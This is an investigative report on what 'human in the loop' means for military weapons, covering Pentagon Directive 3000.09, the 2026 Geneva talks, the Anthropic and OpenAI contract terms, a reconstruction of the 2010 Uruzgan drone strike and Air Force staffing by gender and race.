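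- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

The second group covers Patriot and Aegis when they defend people against missiles in automatic mode.

The directive excludes, among other things, mines, cyber weapons, laser-guided munitions and any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for the war in Iran, because software that sifts data and suggests targets to an analyst is not, on an ordinary reading, a weapon. On that reading, the directive covers the missile but not the list from which somebody chose its target.

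### Why officials cite it anyway

Before the 2023 revision, CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive did not require a human in the loop, and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revised directive does not contain it either. It is easy to assume that the directive has this requirement, and Human Rights Watch, on the opposite side of the debate, made that mistake in 2013.

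The claim has some basis. A weapon stays in the semi-autonomous category only if an operator keeps control over selecting targets, so anyone who wants a programme to avoid the senior review has a reason to keep that operator. In 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. If the department had classified its weapons correctly and granted no waivers, people were still selecting the targets for every new weapon it had built for attack. An official could fairly describe that as the practice, but not as a requirement. "Always" would still be wrong, because the exempt air defences can fire without approval.

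Outsiders can no longer confirm even how the Pentagon uses its review of autonomous weapons in practice. Breaking Defense reports that when campaigners asked at a January 2023 briefing how the Pentagon had used the review, it told them it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes repeated similar refusals later that year.

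The phrase has since appeared in the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, which the military revised in April 2026 and has not published. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine treats "human in the loop" as current practice and anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a human *on* the loop. The doctrine also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official repeated that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but did not explain which decisions are critical. Both statements can be true because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future, but this makes the official's statement a poor guide to what the Pentagon will buy next.

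### Waivers, memos and a pending revision

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces a legal provision requiring the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The provision also applies to any later version of the directive. The notice must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, so a legislator can ask to see it and a journalist can ask whether any have been sent.

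A memo carries less weight than a directive. The Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 memo, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said the requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. The ten projects, some of them at an early stage, are too few out of more than 300 to judge the whole department, but they show that a project can continue without meeting the tenets.

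Civilian agencies have the same problem. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests or searches. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department now allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of the policy, including those on prohibited uses, where law and government-wide policy permit. A legislature can make a human check harder to waive, as the European Union has done for some biometric matches in its AI Act.

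Directive 3000.09 may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September. Military Times still treated the 2023 text as the rule in its report on that month's congressional hearing, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released a replacement by late November. Anyone who receives a quotation from the directive should ask for the date on its first page. The memorandum also holds commanders "responsible and accountable" for keeping AI use within the law, but its closing section gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

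Congress could turn the judgment standard into law. The Senate's June draft of the annual defence act would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Putting the phrase into law would make it harder to remove but would not clarify what it means.

### "Meaningful human control" and the case for "judgment"

The main rival standard comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons and is named after the treaty article on reviewing new ones. In 2013 it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It started from two situations that it expected most people to reject: a machine using force with no human control, and a person pressing "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening. The word "meaningful" excludes the second, where human approval is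 only nominal. Article 36 later specified that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, that the user should have accurate information and time to act, and that somebody should be accountable.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has tried to turn this into limits a lawyer could apply. ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and a rule confining the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a bridge or a family car becomes a military objective only through its location or use. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Limiting the targets is a way of controlling the weapon in advance, because an officer who sends out a munition that attacks only tanks has a much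 better idea of what it will hit than one whose munition attacks cars.

American delegates have long preferred "judgment". They argue that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, without exercising judgment, while an automatic function can carry out a commander's judgment more accurately than manual control. The first point is true, but Article 36 was also concerned about operators who approve strikes by reflex. The second is a real objection to any rule that requires a person to approve each shot. But the argument doesn't explain how an outsider would check that someone exercised judgment. An inspector can find out whether a weapon had a working link and an abort button, but judgment takes place in someone's head, perhaps weeks earlier, and may leave nothing to inspect.

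Allies do not all use the American formulation. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations among them, so in a joint operation it helps to know which country's rule governed the strike.

### What Geneva agreed in 2026

Countries have argued over these words for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), delegates were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase that included each camp's preferred term.

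The expert group finished on the night of 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the speaker who introduced the group's chairman said the group had reached consensus on "elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature, which left open whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) summarises the text, which describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. A provisional draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the Pentagon's definition.

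Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. By its account, the final version:

- dropped references to design and development;
- covered only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) where earlier wording had covered all international law;
- lost its reference to ethics;
- lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

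The second change matters for police and border forces, because human rights law governs most of their use of force. The last change removed much of what Article 36 had meant by "meaningful". Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and does not attribute each cut to a particular state. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public, so outsiders at first could not check accounts like this one against it.

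Governments interpret even the surviving wording differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. An official who says that Geneva has endorsed human control is correct, but a government that builds a weapon with no operator after launch could also claim to have endorsed it.

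The treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November without the mandate to negotiate binding rules that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference settled for a two-year effort by experts to develop an instrument. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

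Reports differ on who was responsible for the UN talks on autonomous weapons ending without a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, says about 100 countries favoured binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying the Guardian, says Russia led the opposition with stalling tactics, while the American delegates hesitated over a binding treaty but looked for wording that everyone could accept. The accounts are compatible, and in both the United States did not want to be bound. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is likely before 2028. The general laws of war still apply, including their rules on who is liable.

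### Contracts as rules: Anthropic and OpenAI

A supplier can also write limits into its terms. Anthropic, whose model Claude was in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to allow it to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. He objected that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently.

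The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans to do either thing, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But "lawful" permits a good deal here. No American statute imposes a general ban on autonomous weapons, and agencies have bought personal data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk.

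Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. In October, Anthropic was asking the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break and published extracts. These allow the model to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The ban depends on Directive 3000.09, which does not require human control over each attack, so on that point the clause seems to add little to the policy. OpenAI defended the agreement by saying that the contract fixed the policies as they stood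 at signing, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract, and that the models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons. A cloud model could hardly steer a drone that has lost its link, but it could still help choose the target beforehand. In March, after criticism, the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

The two companies and the Pentagon were using different categories. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous". It counts a Patriot battery in automatic mode with an operator watching as an autonomous weapon, but Amodei's description would probably exclude that battery.

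Enforcement is the other weakness. June's presidential memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without government approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to limited waivers. Commanders have good reason not to want a supplier to be able to switch off a system during a battle. But a supplier that discovers a forbidden use can then only complain or go to court, and it may never discover the use. A procurement officer should therefore read the clauses on audit and remedies as well as the prohibition.

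### One strike system under three texts

Suppose an army launches ten loitering munitions into an area of 200 square kilometres, where they search for up to two hours. Their software looks for pick-up trucks with a gun mounted on the back, and a munition dives on each truck it finds. An officer has chosen the area, the time and the type of target. The army can buy three versions of the system, each with only one mode.

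| Version | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal | Anthropic's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer must approve each truck | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Probably does not apply, because a person selects each target | Allowed |
| The officer has 15 seconds to cancel each attack | Autonomous, so senior review before development and before fielding | Probably barred, because a pick-up is not clearly military by nature | Unclear, because a person is still watching |
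| No link after launch | Autonomous, with the same review | Probably barred, for the same reason | Barred |

The directive would not ban any of the versions, but the second and third would need six approvals from senior officials, or a waiver. If the software looked for tanks, the Red Cross proposal might also allow those two versions, provided they were predictable enough, but the other two columns would stay the same. OpenAI's clause would give largely the same results as the directive.

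The second version gives a spokesperson the most choice in how to describe it. The Pentagon's reviewers would treat it as autonomous, the army could tell its supplier that it was not *fully* autonomous, and a press officer could call the officer at the screen a human in the loop.

The first version best fits the phrase "human in the loop", but if the munitions find trucks quickly, the officer may have two seconds to approve each one. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. A critic's main objection under the directive would have to rely on the word "appropriate", which is undefined.

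## List the people on whom the decision depends

A decision to strike can depend on people on two continents who have never met, although rules on the use of force tend to refer to "the operator" or "the commander", as though each weapon had one of each. *24/7* (Elish, 2018), an ethnography of American drone operations, cites a 2014 estimate that one continuous 24-hour patrol by the Reaper or its predecessor, the Predator, required four aircraft and a staff of 210, with 61 near the war zone and 149 in the United States.

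Many of the 210 people repair aircraft or maintain the satellite link and have no say in what a missile hits, so the number doesn't measure how carefully anyone checks a target. But it fits Elish's argument that automation rearranges and hides human work rather than removing it. An official can mention only the pilot, and listeners may not think to ask about the other 209 people.

### Work backwards from the trigger

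The list starts with whoever released the weapon. Whoever compiles it can then ask where that person's information came from, who passed it on and who could have told them to wait, and repeat these questions for each person added. The list should record what each person could see, whom they could speak to directly, who employed them, how long they had been in the post and, where records allow, their gender and race.

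An American air strike in Afghanistan on 21 February 2010 is a good case to practise on because the public record is unusually full. A Predator drone followed three vehicles near the edge of Uruzgan province for hours before two Army helicopters attacked them. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), published by the Los Angeles Times, contains the drone crew's conversations. After a court challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union, the Pentagon also released more than 2,000 pages from the Army's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale. The geographer Derek Gregory used those pages to write a long reconstruction of the strike, which begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on Geographical Imaginations.

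| Post | Job | Where | Direct contact with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flies the drone, fires its missile, talks to the troops | Creech air base, Nevada | Ground controller, by radio |
| Sensor operator | Aims the cameras and the laser | Creech | The rest of the drone crew |
| Mission coordinator | Reads and answers text messages | Creech | Screeners, by text |
| Screeners | Study the video and report what it shows | Hurlburt Field, Florida | Mission coordinator and Kandahar, by text |
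| Ground controller | Directs aircraft and clears them to fire | Khod, with the troops | Drone pilot and helicopters |
| Ground force commander | Decides whether to strike | Khod | Ground controller; Kandahar, by satellite phone |
| Duty captain | Follows the mission and arranges support | Kandahar | Senior officers and the lawyer |
| Military lawyer | Advises on the rules | Kandahar | The commander there |
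| Helicopter crews | Fire | In the air | Ground controller |

The screeners, whose whole job was to interpret the video, could not speak to anyone at Khod.

The night's operation also depended on people who weren't watching it. One crew launched the Predator from Kandahar, and the drone's signals passed through a satellite station in Germany. The operation also depended on the engineers who had designed the equipment. One pilot told Elish that the drone's control station felt like the "worst designed system in history". An officer at Kandahar said the troops had probably switched off their satellite radio because its batteries ran down quickly.

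The people involved in a drone strike that killed American troops in Helmand were also widely spread. They included Marine and Air Force personnel at four locations, one of them an analyst in Indiana, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

### How two children became one adolescent

American special forces and Afghan troops had flown in before dawn to search the village of Khod. The three vehicles were several kilometres away, carrying more than 30 civilians, among them students, shopkeepers, men looking for work and families with children. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. The troops were picking up radio talk about Taliban fighters gathering and came to believe the vehicles were bringing some of these fighters.

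At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that the sensor operator swore and asked where, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not to call a rifle. The pilot passed the report to the ground controller as "two possible children".

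The intelligence specialist who read the screeners' earlier messages out to McHale's team insisted that all the sightings before the strike had been only "possible", but that word does not appear in the messages as he read them. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy because the military has not released the full text log. An investigator who asks for only the cockpit recording will miss the text channel, where the children were first reported.

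Some time after 7:30 the pilot relayed a new count of 21 "military-age males", no females and two possible children, although there were women in the vehicles. The ground controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested about 12 without consulting the screeners, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The screeners confirmed this and then revised their own count to one adolescent, so the drone crew was not responsible for every change. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

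When the helicopter crews received clearance to fire, they had heard about 21 men and at least three weapons, but nobody had told them about adolescents or children, according to an account reposted on the blog Dead Wild Roses (*Murder, by the numbers*, 2015).

The request for those helicopters had also changed as it was passed along. The ground force commander had asked for an "AirTIC", an informal special forces term for bringing in aircraft before any fighting starts. At some point the "Air" was dropped, and the crews took off for a "TIC", meaning troops in contact with the enemy. One pilot believed that a 12-man team was about to be overrun.

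Nearly all the changes made a strike easier. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), a report for Article 36, argues that this was because the staff had settled on a strike and were working towards one that would count as lawful. In Holder's account, they looked for weapons, men of fighting age and a movement they could call hostile because they needed these to justify the strike. Holder does not claim that they knew the passengers were civilians. McHale recommended dropping the term "military-age male" because it implied that every adult man was a combatant. *Embodying algorithmic war* (Wilcox, 2017) gives a feminist reading of the strike.

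Holder's explanation fits the cockpit crew well, but not everyone involved. He writes that nobody entertained the idea that the passengers might not be insurgents, but the screeners doubted that the vehicles were attacking, and the lawyer at Kandahar advised against a strike.

### Eight chances to stop the strike

Some of these people could have ordered a halt. Others could only have passed on a fact, asked a question or refused to take part.

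1. **The night duty captain at Kandahar** could have woken a senior officer. He had been in the post for three weeks, and his mission log has no entries for the two hours after 5:36. The operations director, who was asleep, later said that events had met the criteria for waking him. The captain said he hadn't thought it necessary.

2. **The drone crew** could have told the troops that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving. Two fighter jets had flown over just before 7:00, and the convoy had turned west. At 7:10 the lead screener wrote that it seemed to be "evading the area", and then that it was too far from the troops to be flanking them. The coordinator brushed this off and the pilot never relayed it. He later described treating the convoy as a threat as the conservative choice, because it protected the troops.

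3. **The commander at Kandahar**, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, could have ordered the troops to hold fire. His lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, had asked for the distance between the convoy and Khod, which was 12.8 kilometres. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent in the video and advised that there were insufficient grounds for a strike. Petit agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but the ground force commander never heard about the plan. Reaching him meant texting the drone crew in Nevada, who would radio the ground controller, who would ask him to switch on his satellite phone.

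4. **Colonel Gus Benton**, one level higher at Bagram, could have looked at a map. At 8:20 he telephoned Kandahar, and Petit understood him to want a strike. Benton thought the vehicles were closing in on Khod. They had been about 5.5 kilometres away when the drone first saw them and were 15 kilometres away when the helicopters hit them. An icon in the corner of the video showed their direction, and Benton admitted to investigators that he had missed it.

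5. **The ground force commander**, an Army captain, could have kept to his original plan of letting the vehicles come closer. He had the authority to order the strike, and he used it. He believed that his men were being surrounded, because he had intercepted messages about fighters gathering and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages. He said that he had warned Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30. The day duty captain said that Kandahar would have stopped him if he had. The transcripts of his reports available to the investigators ended at 6:50.

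6. **The ground controller** could have declined to clear the helicopters. He told investigators that he would have had to refuse if the target had been a wanted Taliban leader, since that needed higher approval. He was satisfied that the convoy was an imminent threat.

7. **The safety observer at Creech**, a senior pilot called in near the end, could have objected. His duties included making sure that the strike met the rules of engagement.

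8. **The lieutenant leading the helicopters** could have asked what made the threat imminent. By his own estimate, the vehicles needed at least a couple of hours to reach the troops.

The man who made the final decision knew less about the convoy than several people who were watching it.

### The dead and the disciplined

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Holder puts the number of dead at between 16 and 23. According to Gregory, the Army made 23 payments of $5,000 each to families of the dead.

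General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explained that a reprimand usually effectively ends an officer's career. An admonishment stays in a local file. McHale had recommended punishing three Army commanders and three staff officers.

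None of those six was from the drone crew, although McHale criticised the crew most harshly. He wrote that their desire to use lethal force had "skewed their reports". Because he was conducting an Army inquiry, he could criticise Air Force personnel but could not recommend disciplining them. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate its own crew. The US Air Force (2010) responded with a statement that attributed the failings to both "ground and air assets". Anyone counting punishments after a strike should first check whom the inquiry had the power to punish.

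The Predator crew's squadron commander argued that the ground controller had been leaning towards a strike before the crew joined in. Gregory thinks that both he and McHale had a point, and the timings support him. Another aircraft's crew had discussed attacking the convoy before the Predator crew was left alone with it. The Predator crew made the story about a Taliban convoy more convincing and held back the best evidence against it, but they did not start it.

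### Ask what each person is there for

Two lists with the same number of people can offer very different protection, depending on each person's role. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is supposed to do. They describe nine possible roles: correcting errors, stepping in during an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking the liability, slowing things down, connecting the system with its users, keeping a job for a human, and showing that something was done.

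They were writing about people who work with algorithms, and no algorithm selected the Uruzgan convoy. The question still applies there because each role requires something different.

The screeners were there to correct errors. To do that, they needed a way to reach the person who was mistaken, but their corrections had to pass through a crew that disagreed with them. They also needed to be free to speak up. The lead screener worked for a contractor, and she told investigators that she had to be 100 percent comfortable with any assessment because the Air Force could complain to her employer.

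The lawyer, Cowan, was there to give reasons and gave good ones, but the ground force commander did not have to ask for them before striking in what he considered self-defence. Cowan was in the room only because the day duty captain was unsure of the rules and went to get him.

The mission coordinator's main job was to pass information between the screeners and the crew, but he disputed the information instead.

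People who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity often say that a human should at least understand what it means to take a life. This is a serious moral argument, but having a human present doesn't guarantee that understanding. For example, while the passengers struggled to ford a river, the drone pilot said he hoped they would drown.

A system can make it easy to identify who is responsible for a decision while giving that person little of the information they need to make it. The ground force commander could take the liability because he gave the order. This made it easier to know whom to blame afterwards, but it didn't help him find out who was in the vehicles.

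A defender of human control could find hope in this case, because the screeners noticed the children and the lawyer reached the right answer within about half an hour of arriving. The connection between these people and the man giving the order failed, but that can be fixed, for example by giving screeners a direct line to the ground controller. I find this argument more persuasive than the idea that people are useless as a check, though having more people talking on the radio can also slow down troops who really are under attack.

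Procurement officers and legislators should get the purpose of each post in writing before the system is used, because after a disaster an organisation can be tempted to say that the reviewer was there to catch errors, even when it gave the reviewer neither the time nor the information to do so.

### Check who was on shift

A list of posts can look reassuring even when some of them are vacant. In 2019 the US Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 authorised positions, a shortfall of 28 percent, and 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652. These figures come from a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, cited in C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says*. Private contractors were offering sensor operators two to four times what the Air Force paid. Many pilots said constantly changing shifts disrupted their sleep and left them badly fatigued.

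GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the main training unit also had too few instructors and that officials had temporarily shortened the course. The Air Force still based its calculation of how many instructors it needed on a 49-day course, though the course had grown to 83 days.

These figures are now out of date. GAO later recorded that by 2024 the Air Force had enough drone crews to give units regular time away from combat, because of high retention and reduced requirements. The 2019 shortage remains relevant to strikes from those years.

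Jackman (2023), in *‘Manning’ the ‘unmanned’*, describes the strain behind such numbers in the workforce as a whole, in the bodies of individual operators, and in the equipment, where delays interrupt the video. She attended two military drone conferences in Britain, in 2014 and 2015, and took training courses designed by industry. Her access was limited, since conference rules kept her from attributing remarks to speakers, and industry courses are only a stand-in for military training. But her approach is useful to an investigator because video delays and operator fatigue can make each other worse.

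National staffing figures can't show who was at the desk on a particular night. McHale found that nearly everyone on Kandahar's night shift was much less experienced than the day shift, although the hours before dawn were the most dangerous. The officer who would normally have been in charge had gone to help plan another operation. So an investigator should ask for the duty roster, with each person's time in the post and hours worked that week.

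### Include the people who label the pictures

Recognition software watching the Uruzgan convoy would also have depended on the people who labelled its training pictures. A person draws a box around an object in a picture and chooses a label, such as "truck", and engineers adjust the software until its output matches the labels. Its later mistakes can come from a careless label or a badly chosen set of categories. If the labelling instructions include "adult male" but not "child", the software cannot identify a child, even in a sharp picture.

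The definition in *Humans in the Loop* covers people involved in a particular decision, so it excludes labellers, who finish their work months or years earlier. Labellers still belong on the list because the person who accepts the software's recommendation relies on them without knowing who they are.

Some of the people on whom a military system depends don't know that they are contributing to it. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used software to find objects in drone footage, and Google was an early contractor. In February 2019 The Intercept, citing internal Google emails, reported that the company had used crowd workers to label images for the project. They worked through a firm called Figure Eight, some for as little as a dollar an hour, and reportedly had no idea that the work was military. Google had already decided not to renew the contract after protests by its staff.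 The report is evidence of how the Pentagon's suppliers obtained training data, but it did not trace any worker's labels to a strike.

The same kind of work supports domestic surveillance. Flock, an American company, sells police forces cameras that read number plates. In December 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported on training material that Flock had accidentally exposed online. The material showed that the company used freelancers hired through Upwork, including people in the Philippines, to sort footage of vehicles and people in the United States. They transcribed number plates and identified makes and colours of car. Some also listened to recordings and judged whether a person was screaming.

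When software contributes to a wrongful arrest in Ohio, it is more useful to question whoever wrote the labelling instructions, whoever checked a sample of the labels, and the official who accepted the software without asking to see the instructions or the sample than the freelancer in Manila who labelled some of the data. Blaming the freelancer would be unfair, because one wrong label among millions rarely changes anything and the freelancer may have followed the instructions perfectly.

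## Check who holds each post: gender and race in the staffing figures

Armed forces rarely publish the names of the people on duty during a strike, so an investigator may know every post in the chain without knowing the gender or race of anyone who filled it. Staffing records help a little because they show who usually holds each kind of post, though not who held it at the time.

The US Air Force gives every job a specialty code, so anyone with a staffing table that lists the codes can look up each post in a drone crew. Officers who fly drones have codes beginning with 18, such as 18A for attack aircraft and 18R for reconnaissance. Sensor operators, who are enlisted, have the code 1U0. A few enlisted pilots have the code 1U1. GAO reported in 2019 that the Air Force had begun to let enlisted members fly the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone.

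An Air Force table from December 2019 gives the number of women under each code. Air & Space Forces Magazine has newer figures. Its *2026 USAF & USSF Almanac* (2026) lists officers by code as of 30 September 2025, and an earlier edition of the magazine's tables lists enlisted personnel as of September 2024.

| Post | Women in 2019 | Women in the newer tables |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor operators (1U0) | 277 of 2,162 (13%) | 16% of 1,445 (2024) |
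| Officer drone pilots (four 18-series codes) | 124 of 1,783 (7%) | 145 of 2,169 (7%) (2025) |
| Enlisted drone pilots (1U1) | 0 of 69 | 0 of 14 (2024) |
| Air battle managers (13B) | 236 of 1,308 (18%) | 276 of 1,200 (23%) (2025) |
| All enlisted personnel | 20.5% | 21.2% (2025) |
| All officers | 21.8% | 25.1% (2025) |

Air battle managers direct other aircraft from a radar screen. Their job, like a drone pilot's, consists largely of watching a screen and talking on the radio, but the share of women is more than three times as high among air battle managers as among drone pilots.

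The share of women in each post needs to be compared with their share in the group that supplies it. Women make up about a fifth of the enlisted ranks, which supply the sensor operators, and a somewhat smaller share of the sensor operators themselves. They make up a quarter of the officers, who supply almost all the drone pilots, but a much smaller share of those pilots. Between 2019 and 2025 the four pilot codes grew by 386 people, but the number of women in them grew by only 21. If the Air Force paired pilots and sensor operators at random, nearly four crews in five would be two men.

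### Four ways to misread a staffing table

A code describes what someone is qualified to do, which may not be their current job. The December 2019 table lists more than twice the 919 sensor operators in GAO's figures on crew shortages for that year. The larger number probably includes trainees, instructors and others outside the operational crews. An investigator should ask which of these people a table counts, and whether it includes reservists.

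Another easy mistake is to average percentages from groups of very different sizes. In 2025 the Air Force had 1,427 attack drone pilots and 16 experimental test drone pilots, one of them a woman. The correct method is to divide the total number of women by the total number of pilots.

Tables contain mistakes, too. Between the magazine's 2024 and 2025 tables, women's share of bomber pilots falls from 41 percent to 7, while their share of "generalist" pilots rises from 9 percent to 41. Someone much more likely put a number in the wrong row than hundreds of women changed jobs. Checking a surprising figure against the year before can catch such errors.

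Finally, a table of service personnel leaves out contractors. The lead screener in the Uruzgan case, for example, worked for a contractor, so no Air Force table would have counted her.

### Who watches, who fires and who decides

The overall share of women in a drone programme can hide large differences between jobs. This table groups some Air Force posts by what their holders contribute to a strike.

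| Contribution | Post | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Intelligence officers | 34% of 3,068 (2025) |
| Watching | Imagery analysts | 28% of 2,128 (2024) |
| Watching, and guiding the missile | Sensor operators | 16% of 1,445 (2024) |
| Firing | Officer drone pilots | 7% of 2,169 (2025) |
| Directing strikes from the ground | Tactical air control specialists | 1 of 1,288 (2024) |
| Giving legal advice | Military lawyers | 41% of 1,256 (2025) |
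| Commanding a unit | Wing commanders | 8% of 254 (2025) |

In these figures, women make up a much larger share of the people who interpret pictures or give advice than of those who fire or direct a strike. A spokesperson could therefore truthfully say that many women work on drone operations, even if everyone in a position to fire on a given night was a man.

The table is weakest on who approves strikes. A wing commander runs a large unit but may never approve a strike, and the person who does may belong to another service. At Uruzgan, an Army captain on the ground gave the order, so even complete Air Force figures would not have included him. The investigator first has to find out who held the authority, then ask that person's service for its figures.

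The staffing figures also don't show that a different workforce would decide differently, because they don't record decisions. To test this, a researcher would have to compare what different crews did in similar situations. A defender of the present crews could reasonably say that their members all follow the same rules of engagement, whatever their gender or race.

Staffing still affects who writes those rules later. Lieutenant General Sami Said, then the Air Force's inspector general, told reporters in 2021 that pilots have a much better chance of reaching high rank and getting command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that his review found women made up 7.7 percent of pilots but more than 20 percent of officers. Drone pilots seem to share the advantage, since GAO found that the Air Force had promoted them at rates generally similar to other pilots' since 2013. The Air Force had also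 promoted sensor operators at rates similar to other enlisted people's, but enlisted people must become officers before they can command a wing.

### The race figures cover all pilots

Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American bomber force and land-based nuclear missiles, reported that 79 percent of all Air Force pilots in 2023 were white men, down from 89 percent twenty years earlier. This figure includes people who fly fighters, tankers and transport aircraft, and the command does not say whether it includes drone pilots, so it is not evidence that 79 percent of drone pilots are white men.

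Said's review put racial and ethnic minorities at 14 percent of pilots. A later addition to it looked at race and gender together, and Air Force Times reported that minority women were less than 1 percent of active-duty pilots. Separate counts of women and minority pilots don't show this, because both can rise without the Air Force training any Black women. The addition also found that women's share of operations jobs fell as rank rose, whatever their race.

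Black personnel make up a larger share of enlisted members than of officers. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) reports that they were 18.6 percent of the active-duty enlisted force in September 2025. In the magazine's figures for the part-time Air Force Reserve, they were 22 percent of enlisted members and 7 percent of officers.

The totals for enlisted personnel and officers don't prove that sensor operators are more likely than pilots to be Black. They may be, since sensor operators are enlisted and pilots are mostly officers, but the makeup of a specialty can be very different from that of the ranks it recruits from. Women, for example, are about a fifth of enlisted personnel but only 6 percent of those who maintain fighters and drones.

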